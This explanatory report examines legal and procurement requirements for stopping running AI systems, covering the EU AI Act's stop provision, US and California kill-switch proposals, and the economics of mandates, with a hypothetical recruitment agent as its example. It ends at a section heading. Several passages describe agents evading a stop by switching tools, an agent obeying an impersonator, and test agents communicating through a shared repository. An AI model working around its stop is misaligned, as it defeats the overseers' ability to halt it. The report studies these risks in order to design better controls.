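# Legal and procurement requirements for the ability to interrupt AI systems

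## What an interruption requirement asks for

An interruption requirement is a law, standard or contract term under which a person must be able to stop an AI system while it runs. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains one for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, which are subject to the Act's strictest duties. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends something similar, and public agencies and companies can write their own terms into contracts when they buy software. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a law that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

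Politicians and journalists tend to use "kill switch" for all of these requirements, but the requirements differ in what a supplier has to build, who may use it and what it stops. Those differences determine whether a buyer gets anything useful for the money.

### A recruitment agent

Suppose a retailer expects 1,000 applications for warehouse jobs and buys an AI agent to handle them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems with limited supervision. This one reads each application, scores it, ranks the applicants, updates the retailer's personnel database and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. A small software firm built the agent and sells it under its own name. The firm pays a large AI developer for access to the language model that reads the applications and writes the rejections, rather than training its own.

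This layered build is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index excludes single-purpose products such as recruitment tools, but 13 of its 30 entries are enterprise workflow platforms of the kind a company could use to build such a tool.

The AI Act gives each firm in the chain a legal role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The software firm is therefore the provider of the recruitment agent, and the retailer is its deployer. The AI developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can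 integrate into their products.

If the retailer puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it, the retailer becomes the provider, and the software firm owes it cooperation and technical access. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act directs this help toward conformity assessment (showing that a system meets the Act's requirements) rather than toward stopping the system. Rebranding can therefore shift the duty to the party less able to stop the agent.

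Perez also distinguishes the model from the program that carries out its requests. In the example, the model produces text that amounts to a request to send an email, and a conventional program, which holds the password to the retailer's mail account, sends it. Revoking that password stops the emails, whatever the model produces afterwards. This is why Perez wants a stop to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter rather than on instructions to the model.

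A stop capability is the technical and organisational means to interrupt an AI system while it is running. The organisational part is easy to overlook. If a retailer's recruiter spots a fault but has no administrator account, and the administrator has gone home, nobody can stop the system in time even though the control works. A system can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop capability therefore also needs a way to check who is giving the order.

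The AI Act treats the ability to stop a system as part of human oversight, its term for arrangements that let assigned people understand, monitor, override and stop a system. Stopping and oversight overlap only in part. Perez treats the stop as a fail-safe for when ordinary supervision has failed. A stop also need not involve a person, since a machine can halt itself and summon someone afterwards.

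### Six places to halt it

Suppose a fault makes the agent score every scanned CV as if it were blank, and the agent has put 600 applicants below the cut-off. By the time a recruiter notices, 200 rejections have reached applicants, 50 are queued to go out, and 350 haven't been written. Perez identifies six sites at which someone could halt a running agent, and the result differs at each.

His scheme starts with the model, which the AI developer controls and can stop from generating further output. If the developer does so, the agent writes none of the 350 remaining letters, but the program still holds the 50 finished ones and may send them.

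The deployer usually controls the interfaces to tools and services. The retailer's own staff can cut the agent's access to the mail account, which also blocks any queued letters that the mail service has not yet accepted. But the program keeps running, and it may retry or switch to another tool that reaches the same applicants, such as the messaging function in the personnel database. It may also keep marking people as rejected in that database, and nobody will receive an email to show that this is happening.

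Shutting down the server running the program is a more drastic measure, which Perez assigns to the deployer or a cloud operator. If the retailer bought the agent as an online service, it probably has to call the software firm to get this done. The shutdown stops the ranking, at least until someone restarts the program on another machine, but everyone else can still use the model.

The retailer's recruitment program and the AI model ordinarily run on machines that different companies operate. If the AI developer stops the model's servers from answering requests, the recruitment program keeps running, with its earlier instructions still in progress. Other customers on the same servers would also lose service because of a fault in one retailer's hiring.

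The next layer below the servers is the processors, where Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the likely controller. This control hardly exists yet, since export rules govern who may acquire advanced chips but not whether a chip already in place keeps working. Some researchers have proposed processors that run only while they hold a periodically renewed authorisation. This would reverse the usual default, because the machine would stop unless somebody acted to keep it running.

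The last site is the power supply, which a utility or data centre controls. Cutting the electricity stops the equipment in that building, but machines elsewhere keep running. It may also destroy the logs the retailer would need to identify which applicants the fault had affected.

Perez does not claim that the list is complete or offer it as a shutdown sequence. In a footnote he adds another site, the channel agents use to communicate with one another, after a group of OpenAI agents under test communicated through a shared software repository in July 2026.

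In practice, the retailer would first revoke the mail password, because the emails do the harm, then have the software firm stop the program, and keep the server powered long enough to copy the logs. This requires two companies to follow an agreed order, and no law in Perez's survey sets one.

None of these measures recalls the 200 emails that applicants have already received. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, because messages, payments, orders and changed records remain after a halt at any site. The retailer can send a correction, but some applicants will have accepted other jobs by then. A built-in delay would help more. Perez suggests that for some actions the law could require an interval between the instruction and its irreversible effect, for instance by holding a message before it is sent. If the agent held each rejection for a day and the recruiter noticed the fault within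 that day, the recruiter could still withdraw all 200 emails. A supplier could meet a demand for a stop button without offering such a delay.

The AI Act requires a halted system to come to rest in a safe state. Perez notes that the Act does not define the term. A workable definition is a condition in which the system causes no further harm and someone can account for its unfinished work. For the recruitment agent, that would mean a frozen outgoing queue, a list of the people who received a rejection, and a flag on the 350 others to show that their cases are still open. Without the flag, those applicants might wait for an answer until the vacancies were filled. The same problem is more dangerous at chemical plants. Suddenly cutting power there can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order.

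### Four kinds of requirement

A rule can require the product to have a capability. The software firm must then ship the recruitment agent with a control that halts it, and the firm has complied on the day of sale even if nobody ever uses the control. The AI Act's stop provision works this way and binds the provider.

A private duty to stop applies later, when something has gone wrong. Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. The retailer must therefore act on the day the recruiter finds the fault. How effective this duty is depends on what the retailer can find out, and Perez observes that the deployer monitors the system against instructions the provider wrote.

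With a public power, an authority can order a halt even if the company objects. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would combine such a power with a required capability. The Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and it could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply if training the system took more than $100 million in computing and the system brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A bill with those thresholds could cover the AI developer in the example, but it would not cover the small software firm whose product sends the letters.

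A contract term binds only the parties that sign it. The retailer can refuse to buy unless the software firm promises a pause control, a maximum response time and a list of unfinished work after every halt. Such a promise is a procurement condition, a term that a supplier must accept or satisfy to win or keep a contract. Because the software firm does not run the model, it cannot keep its promise alone and needs a matching term from the AI developer. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on information and technical access. Perez finds that this provision does not specify what they owe each other when the system must stop, so parties that want those obligations defined have to negotiate them.

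One kind of requirement does not imply the others. For example, a product can have a stop control that no one is required to use, and an authority can have the power to order a halt that no single company can carry out.

### Who holds the switch

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer operates the kill switch for AI built into business software. The security specialists it quotes favour controls on the customer's side. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert recommends giving each agent its own identity on the cloud platform, so that staff can revoke its access to particular resources. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular would route an agent's requests through a gateway that watches for sudden spikes or unusually large data pulls, and would issue credentials that expire. If its mail password expired every evening,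 the recruitment agent would lose access to the mail account overnight without anyone having to intervene. Both men work for security companies and are offering professional advice rather than test results, but the retailer could adopt most of their advice without the software firm's permission.

A supplier-held switch is the power of a provider, or of a government acting through it, to cut off a system that a customer depends on. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until July 1. If the recruitment agent had run on one of those models, the retailer would have lost it partway through the ranking and had no say in the decision, even though the agent was working properly.

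An interruption requirement can also give the state its own power to stop an AI system. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that California's proposed power is a last resort for imminent dangers that the developer has failed or refused to control. Officials would still need companies to stop the system. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the plan would have developers prepare containment procedures with cloud providers, and it acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

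These arrangements differ in commercial value. A retailer might well pay extra for a control that its own recruiter can use, but it might equally pay to protect itself against a switch held by the supplier, for example by keeping a second model under contract. Evidence that buyers want their own controls therefore doesn't show that they welcome supplier-held ones.

### Three tests of a market requirement

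A market requirement is a feature that a product must have before a supplier can sell it to a given group of buyers, whether the law or the buyers impose the requirement. Three tests help distinguish a market requirement from an ordinary cost of doing business.

**Exclusion** concerns whether the software firm can still sell a recruitment agent that has no stop capability. The answer may vary with the customer. A government agency might reject the product, while a small employer might never ask whether it can be stopped. The answer also depends on enforcement. If the firm can pay an occasional fine and keep selling, the rule raises its costs but doesn't exclude it from the market.

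**Verification** means checking that the control works. The retailer in the example could do this easily by queuing 50 dummy rejections, pressing stop, counting how many arrive and seeing whether the agent can list the rest. California's advisers want developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and Al Bayan reports that independent technical bodies would repeat the tests periodically. Buyers cannot rely on published documents instead. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

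**Reward** concerns whether a better stop capability wins sales, a higher price or wider use. A rival agent might hold its letters for a day and produce a clean list of open cases after a halt. If the retailer compares the two products only on price and ranking speed, the rival gains nothing from the extra engineering. Wider use is the least obvious reward. A retailer that trusts the control may let the agent send rejections by itself instead of only drafting them.

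A product category can pass one test and fail another. If a rule bars products that lack a stop function but nobody verifies that the function works, suppliers may add little more than a button on a screen. If inspectors do check the button but customers pay nothing extra for a better one, suppliers have reason to build only the legal minimum. And if buyers reward good stop capabilities where no rule requires them, the mandate did not create that demand.

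## Economic theory: when a required stop is a cost and when buyers want it

A buyer who could have the same AI agent with or without a stop capability would compare the losses a stop prevents with what it costs. Suppose a staffing company uses a larger version of the recruitment agent to screen applicants for hundreds of employers. The figures in this example are invented.

The agent saves the company €1m a year in staff time. A serious failure, such as wrongly rejecting thousands of people, costs €10m if the agent keeps running and €2m if someone stops it early, so an early stop saves €8m per failure. The supplier spends €100,000 a year providing the stop capability and adds this to the price. Recruiters will also sometimes stop the agent when it is working properly, which delays hiring and costs another €50,000 a year.

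If the chance of a failure is 5% a year, the stop saves the company an average of €400,000 a year (5% of €8m) and costs €150,000, for a net gain of €250,000. At 0.5%, it saves only €40,000, and the company loses €110,000. The stop breaks even when the chance of a failure is 1.875% a year (€150,000 divided by €8m).

The calculation assumes that the stop always works and that somebody always uses it in time. At a 5% risk, if the stop catches fewer than 37.5% of failures, the company loses money on it.

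When the risk of failure is high, the company will buy the agent only if it has a stop. With a 12% chance of failure, an agent without a stop would cost the company €1.2m a year in expected losses and save it only €1m. With a stop, the same agent would leave the company €610,000 better off. A supplier that can't offer a stop would therefore lose this customer even if no law required one.

### When outsiders bear the loss

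So far the example has assumed that the company pays for the whole failure. But much of the harm from wrongful rejections falls on the applicants, who lose wages and may never learn why. If €6m of the €8m falls on them and they can't recover it, the company counts only the remaining €2m when it decides whether to pay for a stop.

| Yearly failure risk | Average loss avoided per year | Gain to company and applicants together | Gain to the company alone |
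|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €40,000 | –€110,000 | –€140,000 |
| 1.875% | €150,000 | €0 | –€112,500 |
| 5% | €400,000 | €250,000 | –€50,000 |
| 7.5% | €600,000 | €450,000 | €0 |

At a 5% risk, paying for the stop would leave the company €50,000 a year worse off, but everyone together would be €250,000 better off. This conflict exists at every risk between 1.875% and 7.5%. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and it is the simplest argument for making the stop compulsory. Liability could also solve the problem. If applicants could reliably sue for their lost wages, the company would count the full €8m and buy the stop voluntarily.

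A mandate that covers every agent imposes a cost on users whose agents rarely fail. Each user at a 0.5% risk loses €110,000, so three such users together lose more than one user at a 5% risk gains. This is an economic reason to limit a stop requirement to high-risk systems, provided that the systems the law classifies as high-risk really are.

### Stops that buyers cannot check

A buyer who wants a stop may be unable to tell a good one from a button that does nothing. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market.

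If buyers can't tell whether an agent's stop works, fake stops could drive out working ones. A working stop is worth €350,000 a year to a staffing company that faces a 5% risk and bears the whole loss, because it avoids €400,000 in expected losses and causes €50,000 in needless stops. If only half the agents on sale have a working stop and the company can't tell which, it will pay at most €175,000 extra for an agent that claims to have one. If the share with working stops falls below two in seven, the company will pay less than the €100,000 that a working stop costs to provide. Honest suppliers then have to leave the market or sell fake stops too.

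Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that this kind of decline is a general feature of markets with hidden quality, and that a minimum quality standard can sometimes make people better off. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he acknowledged that certification would probably do better, since it informs buyers without banning the cheaper product. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable in such a market, and concluded that hidden quality alone does not justify one. Any standard also depends on inspectors who can tell a working stop from a fake.

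### How a mandate removes the price premium

Suppose next that buyers can check the stop and that only one supplier offers it. That supplier can charge the staffing company up to €350,000 a year for a feature that costs €100,000 to provide. If a law then requires every supplier to include a working stop, competition among them pushes the extra charge down towards €100,000. The first supplier loses a margin of up to €250,000 per customer, and the customer keeps most of it.

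The stop has become both a market requirement and an ordinary cost, because no supplier can sell without it or earn anything extra from it. A small price premium for a feature after a mandate therefore does not show that buyers place little value on it.

A company with a 0.5% risk fares worse. It would refuse the stop even if it were free, since needless stops would cost it more than the avoided failures would save. But it still buys the agent, gaining €840,000 with the compulsory stop, compared with €950,000 without it. Its cheapest response is to leave the control unused.

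Losing the premium can also weaken a supplier's reason to keep the stop working. In *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (2003), Kranton studied goods whose quality customers can't observe before they buy. A firm that expects satisfied customers to keep paying a premium has a reason to keep quality high, but Kranton showed that price competition can eliminate that premium. Her model doesn't cover mandates, but a mandate that makes rival products more alike could have the same effect. Inspection would then have to give suppliers the incentive to maintain the stop.

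### Thierer's "false baseline of safety"

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the US think tank R Street Institute, argues against the bill. He expects minimum standards to hold safety back because a legal minimum could become "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet but never exceed, "as opposed to competing on safety".

The best-known model of minimum standards predicts that a minimum leads even the best suppliers to improve their products. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, analysed firms that choose a quality level and then compete on price. Suppose one supplier's agent takes an hour to halt, its rival's takes one minute, and a law sets a limit of ten minutes. The slower supplier has to improve, which makes the two products more alike and forces the faster supplier to compete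 harder on price. The faster supplier then improves its own product to set it apart again, perhaps by adding a reliable list of unfinished work. It can't fully restore the difference in quality, so prices fall relative to quality. In Ronnen's model, even customers who would have bought above the minimum without the law end up with better products.

Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, reached a similar result for two competing firms. Under a minimum standard, both firms raise their quality and the industry's profits fall. Suppliers would then have a reason to oppose a stop mandate even if it improved their products and benefited their customers.

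These results depend on the form of competition. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2011), which studies firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, notes that even a well-chosen standard "may – but need not" raise average quality while lowering quality-adjusted prices.

A more serious weakness for AI agents is that Ronnen's model requires customers to be able to tell quality levels apart. If the staffing company can't measure how quickly an agent halts, the faster supplier gains nothing by improving, and Thierer's prediction becomes much more plausible. Work on certification supports him here. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that when sellers choose which tests to take and disclose, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A certificate that only confirms an agent has a stop function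 would hide every difference above the pass mark. But DeMarzo and colleagues also found that a planner could improve matters by raising the certification standard, which supports a harder test rather than no test.

Thierer also assumes that suppliers would compete on safety without a legal minimum. They might, if customers bear the losses and can compare products. But if applicants bear €6m of the avoidable loss, the staffing company, facing a 5% risk, will pay at most €50,000 for a stop that costs €100,000. No supplier can then offer the stop profitably, so a legal minimum would not displace any competition on this feature.

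These models leave out another danger, which is that staff may watch an agent less closely when they know it has passed an official test. If they then catch fewer than 37.5% of failures, the stop costs the company more than it saves, even though the control works perfectly.

Who sets the minimum also matters. Leland found that a profession or industry that writes its own standard will probably set it too high. Lutz and colleagues found that a high-quality firm that can commit to a quality level before the rules exist leads the regulator to weaken them. A leading AI developer that announces its own shutdown procedure early might therefore face a weaker law. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) is more optimistic about self-regulation. In its model, suppliers may find it in their own interest to set and enforce standards, though less so as monitoring becomes more expensive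 and the group grows. A few large model developers could plausibly manage this, but the thousands of firms that build products on their models would find it harder.

### Can the mandate pay for itself?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that more than cover the cost of compliance. Pollution is often wasted material, and a firm that has to reduce it may find savings it had overlooked. Requiring a stop capability could have a similar effect. To halt an agent cleanly, the supplier has to record what the agent was doing, and those records could make ordinary faults cheaper to find.

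For the staffing company at a 0.5% risk, such savings would have to exceed €110,000 a year before the mandate paid for itself. The obvious objection to Porter's argument is that a profit-seeking firm shouldn't need a law to find that money. Managers do miss some savings, but it is hard to believe they miss them everywhere. A 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly clear evidence that stricter environmental rules stimulate innovation, but mixed evidence that they improve business performance. Porter's argument is therefore a reason to look for offsetting savings from a stop mandate, but a poor basis for assuming they exist.

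### What the AI Act costs

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) contains the most detailed estimate. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared the study for the European Commission while the Act was still a proposal. Renda and colleagues took a reference AI system worth €170,000, listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, and priced most of the work at €32 an hour.

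Human oversight cost €7,764 a year, made up of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of administration and training. The five requirements together cost €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. The share falls to 11% by 2025 after a deduction for work that firms already do.

More than four-fifths of the oversight estimate is for the data scientist. Renda and colleagues mention a stop button or procedure among the possible tasks but don't price it separately. They also list unknowns, including how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight and whether systems would need a redesign, which could easily cost more than everything else in the estimate.

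Renda and colleagues used an EU average labour cost of €32 an hour, although industry experts told them this was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the labour costs would raise the oversight figure to about €15,000. They also did not distinguish between providers and deployers, because they assumed that costs pass down the chain to the end user. The estimate therefore can't show whether the software firm or the staffing company would pay.

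It also doesn't include needless stops. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation raised the related problem that human intervention can do damage where a system has to react very fast, as in high-frequency trading. Replacing the invented €100,000 for the stop with €7,764 lowers the break-even risk in the staffing example from 1.875% to about 0.7%, and needless stops then make up most of the remaining cost. The comparison is rough, because a system that handles hiring for hundreds of employers would probably cost more than €170,000. But it suggests that a supplier could help its customers more by reducing false alarms than by building a cheaper stop button.

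Checking human oversight would add relatively little to the cost. For certification by an outside body, Renda and colleagues allowed two hours to review the documents on oversight and four hours to test it, at €400 an hour. Experts at their workshop warned that testing might cost more because there were no common procedures for AI systems.

Much larger numbers dominated the public debate. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost €31bn over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and many firms already do part of the work. The study's upper estimates fit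 this explanation, since they add up to €31.3bn for 2021 to 2025 with every AI system covered and no deduction for existing practice. With 10% of systems covered and the deduction included, the same five years add up to €2.4bn.

The 10% is an assumption, and CEPS accepts that researchers could challenge it. The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures a firm uses to control and document its work. CEPS put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller says that his figure includes this cost, while Commission staff reply that most AI companies already have such a system and that counting it would be "misleading". A firm without one must pay this cost, which depends little on sales. A setup cost of €330,000 comes to €33,000 per customer for a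 firm with ten customers and €330 for a firm with 1,000. A rule with high fixed costs can therefore exclude a small supplier whose product is safe.

Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, writes that a 50-person company with a high-risk product faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, citing the 2021 study for the lower figure. She heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that was campaigning to loosen the Act. She also describes a manufacturer whose production kept shutting down at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after assessing the Act's requirements. She is a lobbyist and does not name the company, but if the account is accurate, the law discouraged a product meant to prevent needless stops. The burdens she lists include documentation, bias evidence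 and penetration testing, but not a stop function.

All these figures leave out the losses that a stop would avoid, and those losses decided the result in the staffing example. A compliance estimate alone therefore can't show whether an expensive stop requirement is worth the money.

### What buyers and suppliers should do if the theories are right

| Circumstances | Buyers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
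| Buyers bear the loss, face a high failure risk and can test the stop | Pay extra, or refuse an agent without a stop | Offer a stop before any law requires it |
| Buyers face a low failure risk | Decline the stop, or leave a compulsory one unused | Include it only where the law requires it |
| Outsiders bear most of the loss | Decline to pay the full cost | Leave it out until a law or liability changes the calculation |
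| Nobody outside the supplier can test the stop | Pay the same for good and bad stops | Build whatever passes inspection |
| A law sets a minimum and buyers can compare products above it | Get better stops for their money | Improve even if they already met the minimum, and earn less |
| Porter's argument holds | Pay little or nothing extra | Keep the stop even if the law is repealed |

Ronnen and Thierer disagree most clearly about suppliers that already exceed the minimum when a law takes effect. Ronnen's model implies that these suppliers will improve further, while Thierer expects them to stop trying. Prices can't show which of them is right, because the premium for a stop would shrink in either case. A better test is to compare how well the leading products halt before and after a mandate.

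## The EU AI Act's stop provision

Nobody can yet make that before-and-after comparison in the EU. The AI Act's stop provision became law in 2024 but will not apply to products like the recruitment agent until 2 December 2027. No supplier has had to comply with it, and no authority has enforced it. So far there is only the legal text and a draft of the technical standard meant to fill in the details.

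### The wording of Article 14(4)(e)

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. The first three concern understanding, such as interpreting the output correctly and staying aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The fourth is to disregard, override or reverse an output. The fifth, point (e), is to "intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system or interrupt the system". According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they do this through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

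The fourth ability lets a recruiter reverse an output, for example by moving one wrongly rejected applicant back above the cut-off, while the fifth lets her interrupt the system so that the agent doesn't score anyone else. After the fault with the scanned CVs, she would need both.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities. A supplier could argue that a full stop is disproportionate for a tool that only produces a ranking overnight, since the recruiter can ignore it in the morning. The argument is much weaker for an agent that sends emails by itself, because Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

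The word "or" between "intervene" and "interrupt" is also ambiguous. On a literal reading, a control that holds outgoing emails is an intervention, so the software firm might claim that it need not also offer a complete stop. The safe-state condition could cover both interventions and interruptions, or only interruptions. Because a court could read the sentence either way, a cautious supplier would provide both controls and ensure that each leaves the system in a safe state.

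The phrase "a similar procedure" means that the stop need not be a physical button or a single click. A phone call to the software firm's support desk might qualify, but probably not if the desk closes at 6pm and the agent works through the night.

The Act gives the stop control to the people assigned to oversight, whereas anyone present may press an escalator's stop button. Open access doesn't guarantee that somebody will act. Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which riders at a Massachusetts station passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. But under restricted access, a shop manager who hears from ten puzzled applicants can't stop the recruitment agent unless the retailer has assigned him to oversight.

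Article 14(3) also lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. The software firm could therefore write "revoke the agent's mail password" in the instructions and leave the retailer to arrange it.

The Act's preamble is more demanding than Article 14. Recital 73 says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Such constraints matter for an agent that might switch to another tool after losing its mail account. But recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own, and Article 14 contains no rule about a system that works around its stop.

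### What a safe state could mean

IEC 60204-1, an international safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines stopping more exactly, with three categories of stop. The table applies these categories to the recruitment agent, treating its passwords as the equivalent of a machine's power supply.

| Stop category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for the recruitment agent |
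|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | The retailer revokes every password in the middle of a task |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The program freezes the queue, lists the open cases, then loses its passwords |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | The program pauses and keeps its passwords |

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the machine's power cut. A machine that still has power could start moving again. A paused AI agent could also resume if its passwords still worked and another program sent it a task.

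For the recruitment agent, a category 1 stop comes closest to a "halt in a safe state". A category 0 stop would prevent further emails, but the retailer might have to work out which of the 50 queued letters had been sent. But a category 1 stop requires a faulty system to take part in its own shutdown. The software firm could reduce this risk by using a conventional program to freeze the queue, so that the shutdown doesn't depend on the language model, and by keeping the immediate cut-off as a fallback.

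ISO 13850 also requires that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine by itself, so somebody has to give a separate command. Article 14 has no such rule. After a halt, the recruiter could press "resume" without anyone having fixed the fault. Perez finds that existing stop provisions for AI barely address how operation should resume.

A stopped press can no longer crush a hand, but an applicant rejected by a hiring agent still has no interview after the agent halts. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to limit risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so there is a good argument that 350 frozen applications that nobody reopens are not in a safe state, even though the software is idle.

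### From the software firm to the recruiter

According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the Act's technical requirements, which include Article 14. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in its instructions for use. Annex IV requires the technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities to include test reports and an assessment of those measures. None of these provisions sets a maximum stopping time or limits how many emails the system may send after someone presses the stop button.

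The retailer's duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A retailer that names a recruiter as overseer but gives her no way to halt the agent would fail this requirement. Otherwise the retailer may organise its staff as it likes, as long as it follows the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't require weekend cover, the retailer might let the agent run unattended from Friday to Monday.

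Article 26 also requires the retailer to suspend a system that may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer must notify the provider and the authority "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in hours for the notice or the suspension. The retailer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which would help it reconstruct what the agent had left unfinished.

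Once the agent is on the market, Article 20 requires the software firm, as its provider, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the firm has reason to consider that it breaches the Act. The firm can disable an agent that the retailer is already running only if the firm has kept some control over the agent. Article 20 thus gives providers a legal reason to keep a supplier-held switch. Article 14's safe-state condition applies to the stop used by the deployer's overseers, but Article 20 has no matching condition for the provider's switch.

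Legal scholars have focused on this division of labour. Lena Enqvist analysed the proposed Act in a 2023 article subtitled "What, When and by Whom?", and Melanie Fink has written a chapter on Article 14 for a forthcoming commentary. Perez cites both to support his view that legal work on stopping AI lags behind the engineering. He argues that provisions like Article 14(4)(e) rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

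Perez is too severe on the first point, since Articles 14 and 26 together give the power to people the deployer chooses. His point about timing is stronger, because the duty to suspend depends on what the retailer has "reason to consider", and 20 odd-looking rejections might or might not be enough. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that simplistic assumptions about human oversight can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear (EDPS, 2025).

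### What the authorities can order

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. If an authority has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has at most 15 working days to do this, or less where other product law sets a shorter limit, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market.

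The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use. An authority can therefore order the software firm to switch off the recruitment agent, but the firm has to do it, because no article gives officials the means to do it themselves. The procedure is also slow, since it allows 15 working days and the agent could send its 50 queued emails in minutes.

Articles 80 and 82 widen the power to give orders. Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a provider's claim that a system isn't high-risk. Article 82 lets an authority demand measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. An agent with a fully working stop button could fall under Article 82 if it consistently rejected suitable applicants.

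The Act's paperwork requirements are easier to enforce than its stop provision, because an inspector can find a missing document in an afternoon without testing whether the system stops. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists seven formal failures, such as a missing CE marking (the provider's sign that a product meets EU rules), a missing registration or an unavailable technical file. If the provider doesn't correct a failure, the authority must restrict the product or have it withdrawn.

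Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a separate power over the language model inside the agent. Under Article 93, it can request that the model's provider comply with the rules, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Here too, the provider carries out the request. Withdrawing a model would affect every product built on it, as Anthropic's withdrawal did in June 2026.

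The Commission's AI Office will also supervise some complete systems. It has exclusive responsibility where the same company, or group of companies, develops both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. A national authority would therefore supervise the small software firm, but the AI Office would supervise the AI developer if it sold its own recruitment agent. The AI Office can order access to a system, which would let its staff test the stop. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it obeys an order.

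Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. The maximum would be €300m for a company with a turnover of €10bn and €60,000 for a software firm with a turnover of €2m. The smaller fine is less than the €100,000 a year that a working stop cost in the staffing example. But a firm can't simply pay the fine and carry on, because the authority can also take its product off the market. On paper, the Act therefore makes a stop capability a condition of sale for high-risk systems.

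### Who tests the stop before sale

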